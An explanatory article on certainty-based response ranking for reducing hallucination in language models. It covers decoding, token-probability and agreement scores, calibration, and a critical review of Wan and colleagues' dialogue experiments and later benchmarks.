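# Choosing among sampled answers by model certainty to reduce hallucination

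## Hallucination, sampling and the model's certainty

Certainty-based response ranking (CRR) is a method for reducing hallucination in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. CRR samples several candidate answers to the same input, computes a certainty score for each, and returns the highest-scoring one. The score can be any number derived from the model's probabilities, its samples or its self-assessment. Wan and colleagues named the method in 2023 and used it to reduce unsupported statements in dialogue. The method relies on a model's wrong answers tending to get lower certainty scores than its right ones. How reliably they do depends on the score and the kind of error.

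### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false about the world or unsupported by the text the user supplied. Faithfulness is an answer's agreement with that text, and factual accuracy is its agreement with the world. An answer can have one without the other. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and pastes in a travel leaflet that misprints the year as 1899. The tower opened in 1889, so the answer "1899" is faithful but factually wrong, while "1889" is factually accurate but contradicts the leaflet.

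Whether an answer needs to be faithful to a source or factually accurate depends on the task. A summary of a contract should reproduce its terms, including any mistakes, while an answer about a drug dose has to be correct. Researchers call both failures "hallucination", but a result about one may not apply to the other. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, count any nonfactual content as hallucination, so their definition covers only factual accuracy.

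They also describe the main ways to detect it. A developer can compare answers with verified ones, but mostly before release, because nobody has verified answers ready for the questions users will ask. Comparing answers with a source text works during use, if such a text exists. Measuring the model's uncertainty requires neither verified answers nor a source text, which is the main attraction of certainty scores. This is also a limitation, because a certainty score reflects the model's behaviour and contains no independent information about the tower. With the misprinted leaflet in its input, a model may well give "1899" a very high probability.

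### How often current models are wrong

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, in October 2026. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that the model answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10.

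Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a "hallucination rate" of 11%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate by dividing the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals, and not by all questions. These figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered roughly 59 questions in 100 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declined to answer most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1's rate by the same definition is about 69%. It answered more questions correctly, but when it did not have the correct answer, it was far more likely to guess than to decline.

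A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the first version of the benchmark, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two sets of scores.

These are difficult questions, and people mostly ask chatbots easier ones. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the responses to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate. Recurring errors included out-of-date figures presented as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied in all of it. In a handful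 of cases, a chatbot also answered the same question inconsistently. Some of that may come from changes to the models or to the information available to them over the ten weeks. But answers can vary from one minute to the next even when neither has changed, because of how a model generates text.

### Generating an answer token by token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

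A token probability is thus the probability of one token given the prompt and everything generated so far. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36. For long answers such products become extremely small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log 0.9 + log 0.5 + log 0.8 = −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.02

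A log-probability is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens gives their mean, here −0.34, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare.

These numbers measure how likely the model is to produce a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. If there are twenty natural ways to phrase a correct answer, the model spreads its probability across them, so each one may have a low probability even when nearly all of the probability falls on the same fact.

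### Decoding rules and why samples differ

A user asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model is about to generate the year. In this simplified example, each year is one token and only five years have nonzero probability. The correct year, 1932, has probability 0.5.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns 1932 every time. But it considers only the next token, so it can miss the answer with the highest overall probability. If one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, the pair has probability 0.18. Another opening token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding never finds that pair because it chooses the first opening. Beam search, which is also deterministic, reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers at once. At each step it extends all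 of them and keeps the few with the highest total log-probability.

Sampling does. The program draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them in one of these ways:

- Temperature changes how evenly the probabilities spread. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature T below 1 favours the leading token, and one above 1 gives the others a better chance. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.
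- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is small where one token dominates and large where many are plausible, whereas top-k keeps the same number everywhere.

Applied to the five years, the adjustments give these chances of drawing each one:

| Year | Unadjusted | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
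|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1930 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1931 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1923 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Five samples from the unadjusted probabilities might be 1932, 1930, 1932, 1923 and 1932. All five would agree only about 3 times in 100. The differences grow in a longer answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the program has drawn "1930", the model computes later probabilities with 1930 in the text, and the sentences that follow tend to fit the wrong date.

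The decoding settings therefore matter a good deal for CRR. At a very low temperature, the candidates are nearly identical, so there is little to choose between. A high temperature produces more varied candidates but also more wrong answers.

### Ranking and thresholding

Certainty scores come from three sources. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce each token in its answer. Agreement between samples measures how closely an answer matches the model's other answers to the same input. Self-assessment means asking the model whether its answer is correct, or how likely it is to be correct.

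People use such scores to rank candidate answers or, by setting a threshold, to decide whether to answer at all. To rank, the program compares the candidates for one question and returns the one with the highest score. Bouchard and Chauhan use thresholds, predicting a hallucination whenever an answer's score falls below a chosen value. If three candidates score 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22, ranking returns the first, however low its score. A threshold of 0.5 rejects all three, and the system abstains, meaning it declines to answer.

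Ranking uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change the ranking. A threshold works only if a given score carries about the same risk of error from one question to the next. Bouchard and Chauhan note that average negative log-probability (the mean log-probability with its sign reversed) has no upper bound and is hard to interpret by itself, which makes it more useful for ranking. They convert their own scores to a scale from 0 to 1 where necessary, but a score of 0.8 on that scale need not mean an 80% chance of being right.

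### Calibration and AUROC

A confidence score is an estimated probability that an answer is correct, which either the model outputs or a program computes for it. Calibration is how closely these scores match the actual rates of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers.

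AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 for guessing.

Take six answers to six different questions:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

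Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.95 and the wrong answer scores 0.96, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, which is good. The calibration is poor, because the scores average 0.965 while only four of the six answers, or 67%, are right. Anyone who read the last answer's 0.94 as a 94% chance of being right would badly misjudge it. By contrast, a score of 0.67 for every answer would be well calibrated, since it almost exactly matches the share of right answers, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

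A developer with enough graded answers can often fix this kind of poor calibration by mapping the scores onto realistic probabilities. The mapping keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking, and CRR depends on how the scores rank candidates for the same question. An ordinary AUROC, like the one above, pools answers to different questions, so a score can do well on it just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Within-question AUROC removes that advantage by comparing only candidates for the same question.

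### The ceiling on any selection rule

Ranking can return a correct answer only if the model has produced one, however good the score. Pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct, is therefore the upper limit on the accuracy of any rule for choosing among those candidates.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model is always right on 60, right half the time on 20, and always wrong on 20. A single answer per question gives an expected accuracy of 70% (pass@1). With five candidates per question, each of the 20 uncertain questions has a 31 in 32 chance of at least one right answer, so pass@5 is about 79%. Perfect selection among the five would gain about 9 percentage points over a single answer. More candidates would add less than one further point, because the model never answers the last 20 questions correctly, and only abstention or outside information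 can help with those.

Actual models could also gain some accuracy from choosing among several answers, even on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images, grouped in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt. They succeeded at least once in four attempts in every family, but on all four in only 85.8% of families on average. The best result on that stricter measure was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

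So when these models failed, they could usually still solve the same task or a close variant of it, which is when choosing well among candidates could help. The figures are only a rough guide to how much it would help. The attempts within a family differ in their prompts, so they are not candidates for one identical input. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, which makes errors more common than on easy questions in general. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results bear less directly on the text questions used in most research on certainty scores.

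## The original method: ranking dialogue responses by certainty

CRR comes from research on dialogue. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed two versions of it in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, to make chatbots keep to a passage supplied with the conversation. P-CRR ranks candidates by mean log-probability. S-CRR ranks them by an agreement score, which measures how far each candidate agrees in meaning with the others. Their experiments measure faithfulness to the passage, not factual accuracy. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon, presented the work in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

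### Replying from a passage

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a model receives the conversation so far and a short passage, and has to reply using the passage. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination here if it goes beyond the passage.

Human conversations are poor training data for this task. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a widely used dataset, one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers with access to a Wikipedia passage. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) found in *FaithDial* that 71.4% of the wizards' replies contained hallucinations. In one conversation, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage only describes surfing, but the wizard claims to love it. A chatbot trained on such replies learns to make up personal experiences.

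Dziri and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite the unfaithful replies. In the new version, the wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, then passes on the passage's description of surfers. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. Three other workers checked 500 of the edited replies and judged 94.4% of them faithful. The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has about 50,000 turns. Wan and colleagues used it to train and test their models.

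### Uncertainty-aware beam search

The closest earlier method was a variant of beam search. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, started from the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It is 1.33 for the five years in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, and would be 1.61 if all five were equally likely.

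Xiao and Wang began with image captions, where a hallucination is an object or action that isn't in the picture. Hallucination rose with entropy in all four of their captioning models. In one, about 3% of the verbs with entropy of 0.8 or less did not fit the picture, compared with 44% of those with entropy above 4.

Xiao and Wang then split the uncertainty into two parts by training five models of each design and comparing their predictions. Suppose there are three models and three possible tokens. If every model gives each token a probability of one third, the predictions match and all the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the data. If each model gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the others, the predictions conflict and almost all the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the limits of what the models have learned. Xiao and Wang calculate the epistemic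 part as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. This gives 1.10 − 1.10 = 0 in the first case and 1.10 − 0.11 = 0.99 in the second.

Uncertainty-aware beam search subtracts a penalty from each partial answer's total log-probability:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

Here x is the input, y is a partial answer, u is its accumulated uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a heavy penalty on epistemic uncertainty (λ = 80), one captioning model's share of hallucinated objects fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, but its captions also mentioned fewer objects, 6,493 instead of 7,328. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty worked less well. At the highest setting, 28.4% of captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

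Xiao and Wang also tried the method on sentences that describe tables. Human raters judged 79% of sentences faithful with no penalty, 84% at λ = 10 and 80% at λ = 20. The share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 83% and then 73%. The raters judged only 100 sentences per setting, so the differences in faithfulness could be due to chance, but the drop in fluency at λ = 20 is too large to be.

Wan and colleagues objected that token entropy doesn't reflect the meaning of the whole reply. If a model gives "film" and "movie" equal probability, its entropy at that token is high, even though the reply means the same with either word. They also pointed out that the penalty works only inside beam search, so it can't be used with top-k or nucleus sampling. They further complained that Xiao and Wang had tested only image captions, but Xiao and Wang had also run an experiment with tables.

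### Sampling, scoring and ranking

CRR chooses among responses after the model has produced them, without changing the generation process. In most experiments, Wan and colleagues sampled five candidates independently for the same conversation and passage, scored them, and returned the one with the highest score.

For a reply s with T tokens, the P-CRR score is the mean log-probability:

(1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

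Each probability also depends on the conversation and the passage. A three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores −0.34, and one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.14, so P-CRR ranks the second higher. Averaging makes replies of different lengths easier to compare, but it has side effects. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the probabilities while generating. However, a company that offers a model online may not disclose these probabilities.

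S-CRR needs only the text of the candidates. With N candidates, the agreement score of candidate sᵢ is

AS(sᵢ) = Σ E(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, N

where E(sᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that the two candidates support one another in meaning. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model supplies this number. An NLI model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

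Suppose the passage states that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. A user asks where he was born, and three of five candidates answer Mississippi while two answer Memphis. Let E be 0.9 for two candidates with the same answer, 0.1 for two with different answers, and 1 for a candidate compared with itself. The scores are then:

- each Mississippi candidate: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.0
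- each Memphis candidate: 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2

S-CRR returns one of the three Mississippi replies, much as a majority vote would. In practice, small differences in E would break the tie between them. If three candidates had answered Memphis, S-CRR would have scored them 3.0 and returned one of them, because it compares the candidates only with one another, not with the passage.

Entailment also has a direction. "Born in Tupelo, Mississippi" entails "born in Mississippi", but the reverse is not true. Wan and colleagues define E as mutual support without specifying how to combine the two directions. The choice could matter, because counting only what a candidate entails would favour specific replies, while counting only what entails the candidate would favour vague ones.

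### The argument that agreement estimates probability

Wan and colleagues argue that the agreement score can stand in for probability when a model's probabilities are hidden. Their proof has two main assumptions:

- The probability of generating sᵢ, given that the model has generated sⱼ, is proportional to E(sᵢ, sⱼ).
- Once the sample is large enough, another candidate adds no information about the input.

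From these they derive that P(sᵢ | x), the probability of a candidate given the input, is proportional to AS(sᵢ).

They tested the assumption that extra replies mostly repeat the meanings already in a large sample by drawing a set of replies and then a second set of the same size. With more than five replies per set, over 90% of the second set matched the meaning of earlier replies.

The assumption about E is harder to accept, because E depends on meaning while probability depends on exact wording. "He was born in Mississippi" and "Mississippi is where his birth took place" support each other almost completely, but a model is far more likely to generate the plainer sentence. The agreement score is better understood as a rough estimate of the total probability a model gives to all wordings of a meaning. Even if the theorem held, it would apply to the probability of a whole reply, while P-CRR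 uses the average per token. So the two versions could still choose different candidates, and in the experiments they gave different results in nearly every setting.

### How certainty and hallucination correlate

The experiments used four models trained on FaithDial: GPT2-small (117 million parameters), T5-base (220 million), GPT2-medium (345 million) and OpenLlama-3B (3 billion). Before testing CRR, Wan and colleagues checked whether faithful replies had higher certainty scores than hallucinated ones. They sampled five replies to each test conversation, using nucleus and top-k sampling together, and used a classifier to label each reply as faithful or hallucinated.

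Faithful replies scored higher on average in all four models, by both measures. But the correlations with hallucination were weak, ranging from −0.17 to −0.27 for mean log-probability and from −0.09 to −0.17 for the agreement score, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, was still tiny in each case, and one was below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

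A correlation of −0.09 can be weak and still statistically significant because the sample is large. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), a later study of decoding methods, reports that FaithDial's test set has 3,539 samples. Five replies to each would make about 17,700, and chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.015 in a sample that large. Replies to the same conversation resemble one another, so the effective number is lower, but −0.09 would be statistically significant even with 3,539 independent replies.

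A weak correlation can still be useful here because hallucinations were rare. Only 8.8% of GPT2-small's replies were hallucinated with these sampling settings, so its correlation of −0.27 means the average scores of faithful and hallucinated replies are almost one standard deviation apart. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.75. The same calculation for T5-base's agreement score, which had the weakest correlation, gives about 0.57, not much better than guessing. These figures pool replies to different conversations, so the AUROC among replies to the same conversation may be lower.

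*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar pattern in answers based on supplied text. The highest token probability averaged 0.41 for correct answers and 0.25 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

### Results of ranking

For the main experiment, Wan and colleagues returned the top candidate of five and used the same classifier to count faithful replies. They tested on FaithDial and on two collections that they had not used for training. CMU-DoG contains conversations about films, with passages from Wikipedia. TopicalChat draws its passages from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. With nucleus sampling, the percentages of faithful replies were:

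| Test set | Model | No ranking | P-CRR | S-CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | GPT2-small | 91.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| FaithDial | GPT2-medium | 93.8 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| FaithDial | T5-base | 87.7 | 95.3 | 89.1 |
| FaithDial | OpenLlama-3B | 95.7 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT2-small | 38.3 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT2-medium | 43.4 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| CMU-DoG | T5-base | 47.6 | 54.8 | 52.4 |
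| CMU-DoG | OpenLlama-3B | 45.1 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| TopicalChat | GPT2-small | 14.6 | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| TopicalChat | GPT2-medium | 17.0 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| TopicalChat | T5-base | 26.4 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
| TopicalChat | OpenLlama-3B | 23.5 | 25.9 | 23.7 |

On FaithDial, P-CRR cut GPT2-small's hallucinated replies from 8.8% to 2.4%, and S-CRR cut them to 4.3%. With top-k sampling, which produced more hallucinations before ranking, the share of faithful replies rose from 83.4% to 95.6% with P-CRR and 89.9% with S-CRR. These gains are far too large to be sampling noise, and they show that the scores can separate faithful from hallucinated replies to the same conversation, at least as the classifier judges them.

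The method helped less on datasets where the models did badly. On CMU-DoG, P-CRR added 7 to 12 percentage points, but roughly half the replies were still hallucinated. On TopicalChat, more than 70% of replies were hallucinated under every ranking method. Either the models seldom produced a faithful candidate, or the scores failed to rank it first. Pass@5 would distinguish these explanations, but Wan and colleagues do not report it.

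Across all models, test sets and decoding rules, ranking lowered faithfulness in nine of 72 comparisons with no ranking, none of them on FaithDial. One of the nine used nucleus sampling, where P-CRR lowered T5-base's result on TopicalChat from 26.4% to 23.8%. The other eight used beam search. On CMU-DoG, GPT2-small fell from 43.2% to 42.9% with P-CRR, a drop small enough to be chance, while OpenLlama-3B fell from 44.1% to 41.9% with P-CRR and 40.6% with S-CRR. Beam search is deterministic, so the candidates were presumably the finished replies from a single search, which tend to be too similar for ranking to make much difference.

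The beam search results also fit poorly with the idea behind P-CRR, that more probable replies are more faithful. Beam search looks for probable replies, so if the idea is right, it should do well without any ranking. It did for T5-base, where 99.3% of replies on FaithDial were faithful, compared with 95.3% for nucleus sampling with P-CRR. Changing the decoding rule therefore helped this model more than ranking did. But for the other three models, beam search was the worst of the three decoding rules on FaithDial, with 66.0% to 71.6% of replies faithful. Wan and colleagues wrote their own beam search program and do not explain the difference. The cause could be a fault in that program or something about these models' most probable replies.

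They also ran uncertainty-aware beam search on GPT2-small, which scored 65.0% on FaithDial against 66.0% for ordinary beam search. They concluded that controlling uncertainty token by token is less effective. But they set λ to 0.2 for epistemic uncertainty, citing Xiao and Wang's released code, whereas Xiao and Wang used values from 10 to 80 in their captioning experiments. If the two programs measure uncertainty on the same scale, the penalty was a fiftieth of the weakest one in those experiments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the older method.

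### Five, ten and twenty candidates

Wan and colleagues repeated the FaithDial test on GPT2-small with more candidates. The percentages of faithful replies were:

| Decoding and ranking | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, P-CRR | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Beam search, S-CRR | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Top-k, P-CRR | 95.6 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Top-k, S-CRR | 89.9 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
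| Nucleus, P-CRR | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Nucleus, S-CRR | 95.7 | 97.1 | 97.7 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that S-CRR benefits from more candidates and P-CRR hardly does. It makes sense that S-CRR would benefit, since each additional candidate gives it another response to compare with the rest. The figures support their conclusion for beam search but mostly not for sampling, because P-CRR's share of replies without hallucinations started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise. With nucleus sampling, going from 5 to 20 candidates cut hallucinated replies by nearly half for both methods, from 2.4% to 1.3% with P-CRR and from 4.3% to 2.3% with S-CRR.

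P-CRR with 5 candidates also did about as well as S-CRR with 20. It takes much less computation, since S-CRR has to generate four times as many replies and compare 190 pairs of them. S-CRR is mainly worth using when token probabilities are unavailable.

### What the chosen replies look like

Wan and colleagues give four examples with nucleus sampling, two for each version. In one, the passage states that Guns N' Roses has released six studio albums and sold more than 100 million records. Without ranking, the model replied that the band had "released over 100 million albums worldwide". The reply chosen by S-CRR was clumsily worded but correctly mentioned sales of more than 100 million records.

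Another example uses the passage about Presley's birthplace in Tupelo. The unranked reply said he was born in Memphis. S-CRR chose "He was born in Mississippi," which is faithful to the passage but less specific.

P-CRR's examples show that small changes in wording can matter. One passage calls "Heartbreak Hotel" Presley's first single for the record company RCA. The unranked reply called it his first single, while the reply chosen by P-CRR included "RCA". Another passage says that Eugen Sandow, widely considered the first modern bodybuilder in the West, recommended controlling one's diet in the 1910s. The unranked reply addressed the user as Sandow. P-CRR chose a reply that named Sandow but said people considered him the first modern bodybuilder in the 1910s. The passage gives that date for his dietary advice, not his reputation, so a strict reader might still object.

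### The classifier as judge

All the percentages above depend on a classifier that Wan and colleagues took from earlier work. It was trained on FaithCritic, a dataset that Dziri and colleagues derived from FaithDial. FaithCritic contains about 14,000 hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, including the rewritten replies. Dziri and colleagues' own classifier, trained on the same dataset, correctly labeled 86.5% of FaithCritic's test examples and 71.6% of those in BEGIN, a separate dialogue benchmark.

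Dziri and colleagues compared the classifier's verdicts with those of human raters. For a T5 model trained on FaithDial, the percentages of hallucinated replies were:

| Test set | Classifier | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| CMU-DoG | 21.8 | 48.4 |
| TopicalChat | 59.3 | 41.0 |

The human raters judged only 200 replies for each test, but differences of 18 to 27 points are much too large to be due to chance. These differences are also larger than the 3 to 8 points that P-CRR gained on FaithDial with nucleus sampling. The true rate of hallucination after ranking is probably well above the 1% to 5% that Wan and colleagues reported.

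The gain could still be real if the classifier misses the same share of hallucinations with and without ranking. But P-CRR might get more replies labeled faithful partly by choosing ones in FaithDial's style, whether or not the passage supports them. A model trained on FaithDial gives high probability to replies that resemble FaithDial's, and the classifier learned to label FaithDial's rewritten replies as faithful.

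A classifier and human raters can disagree about how much a method reduces hallucination. Dziri and colleagues added a training objective that teaches the model to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones. The hallucination rate fell by two thirds according to the classifier, from 4.3% to 1.4%, but by only a seventh according to human raters, from 23.2% to 19.9%. If P-CRR's gains shrank as much under human rating, the method would be a modest improvement, not the near-elimination of hallucination that the FaithDial figures suggest. Human ratings of ranked and unranked replies would show whether they do.

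Unsuitable automatic measures have distorted results in other research on hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined detection methods that researchers had evaluated with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Under measures closer to human judgement, the performance of some established methods dropped by up to 45.9%.

### Checking candidates against the passage

CRR also leaves out the obvious alternative of returning the candidate that the passage supports best. The passage is available when the model replies, so a program could compare every candidate with it. S-CRR already uses an NLI model, and comparing five candidates with the passage takes five comparisons instead of ten. Dziri and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on general NLI data correctly classified 81.6% of FaithCritic's examples, so even an off-the-shelf model might do this fairly well.

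Rashkin and colleagues had already proposed checking sampled replies in 2021. Their method keeps sampling until a reply satisfies a set of evaluation measures, according to the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024). Wan and colleagues did not compare CRR with either approach, so their results support ranking by certainty over not ranking, but not over checking replies against the passage. They also did not test CRR without a passage, where it would be most useful.

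### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of CRR or used it under that name, but researchers have continued to work on the same problem. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) timed eight decoding methods on FaithDial, none of them CRR. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* tested decoding methods on FaithDial with Llama2-7B-chat, a general chatbot more than twice the size of Wan and colleagues' largest model.

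It is therefore unclear how well the original results carry over to current chatbots, which are much larger and were not trained on one narrow style of dialogue. In the four original models, a high mean log-probability partly reflected how closely a reply resembled FaithDial, which is not the case for a general chatbot.

*HalluCounter* (2025), a later method, also compares several sampled replies to the same question. It detects hallucinations from how consistent the replies are with each other, without using token probabilities. Unlike S-CRR, it also measures how consistent each reply is with the question.

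## Scores built from token probabilities

P-CRR uses mean log-probability, but token probabilities also give other scores, including total log-probability, entropy and self-certainty. These scores can rank different candidates first, mainly because they weight long answers and unlikely tokens differently.

### Four scores

Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model's vocabulary has V. At position i, the model gives each vocabulary token j a probability pᵢ(j), and yᵢ is the token that actually appears in the answer. A higher score means more certainty in each case:

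| Score | Formula | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | Tokens in the answer |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | Tokens in the answer |
| Negative entropy | (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j) | Whole vocabulary |
| Self-certainty | −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V pᵢ(j)) | Whole vocabulary |

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the negative mean log-probability. A candidate with lower perplexity always has a higher mean log-probability, so the two scores give the same ranking.

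The scores that use the whole vocabulary have a weakness, which is that at a given position they are the same whichever token is drawn. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the model gave 1932, the correct year, a probability of 0.5 and 1950 a probability of 0.05. The log-probability of that token is −0.69 in a candidate with 1932 and −3.00 in one with 1950. The entropy is 1.33 in both candidates, and self-certainty is also the same, because these scores describe the model's prediction before the program drew a year.

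Entropy and self-certainty can't rank single-token candidates. They can distinguish longer candidates, because the model's later predictions depend on earlier tokens. But at the first token where two candidates differ, which may be the one that matters, only the log-probabilities distinguish them.

### How length affects the scores

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, where the last is a doubtful date, its total log-probability is −1.02 and its mean is −0.34. Adding three tokens of padding, each with probability 0.95, raises the mean to −0.20, although the date is as doubtful as before, and lowers the total to −1.18.

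Mean log-probability favors answers padded with predictable words. Total log-probability favors short answers, because each extra token can only lower the sum. An answer that gives a date and a useful explanation scores lower than one that gives only the date, even if the model assigns every word in the explanation a probability close to 1.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They plotted several scores, including self-certainty, against the length of responses to maths problems. Longer responses tended to score higher on all of them except self-certainty, which hardly varied with length. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so its formula doesn't rule out a length effect on other problems.

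Repetition is an extreme case of padding. A model that gets stuck repeating a sentence soon gives each repeated token a probability close to 1, which pulls the mean log-probability towards zero. Kang and colleagues compared 64 responses to each level 4 problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They found that perplexity favoured responses that contained no answer, often because the model had repeated itself or stopped early. Self-certainty gave these responses low scores.

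### Why the most probable output can be a poor one

Research on machine translation had already shown that a model's most probable output can be useless. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find the output with the highest total log-probability for each sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was an empty translation. Ordinary beam search produced better translations because it usually missed these outputs.

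For example, suppose a good translation has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total log-probability is 30 × −0.357 = −10.7. If the model gives a probability of just 0.0001 to ending the output immediately, the empty translation scores higher, at −9.2. Dividing by length fixes this case, since the mean is −0.36 for the good translation and −9.2 for the empty one, but it brings back the problem with padding.

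Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the fault lay more with the search for a single most probable output than with the models. The models spread their probability over so many translations that the top one had a tiny share, which made it close to arbitrary. Samples matched the statistics of human translations much better. They recommended using the whole distribution to choose a translation, an idea close to the agreement score in S-CRR.

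CRR avoids the worst of this because it ranks only the candidates it has sampled. An empty output with a probability of 0.0001 would appear in about one of every 2,000 sets of five candidates. But as a program samples more candidates, the highest score becomes more extreme, and ranking by probability becomes more like searching for the most probable output. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that as perplexity falls, text improves at first and then gets much worse.

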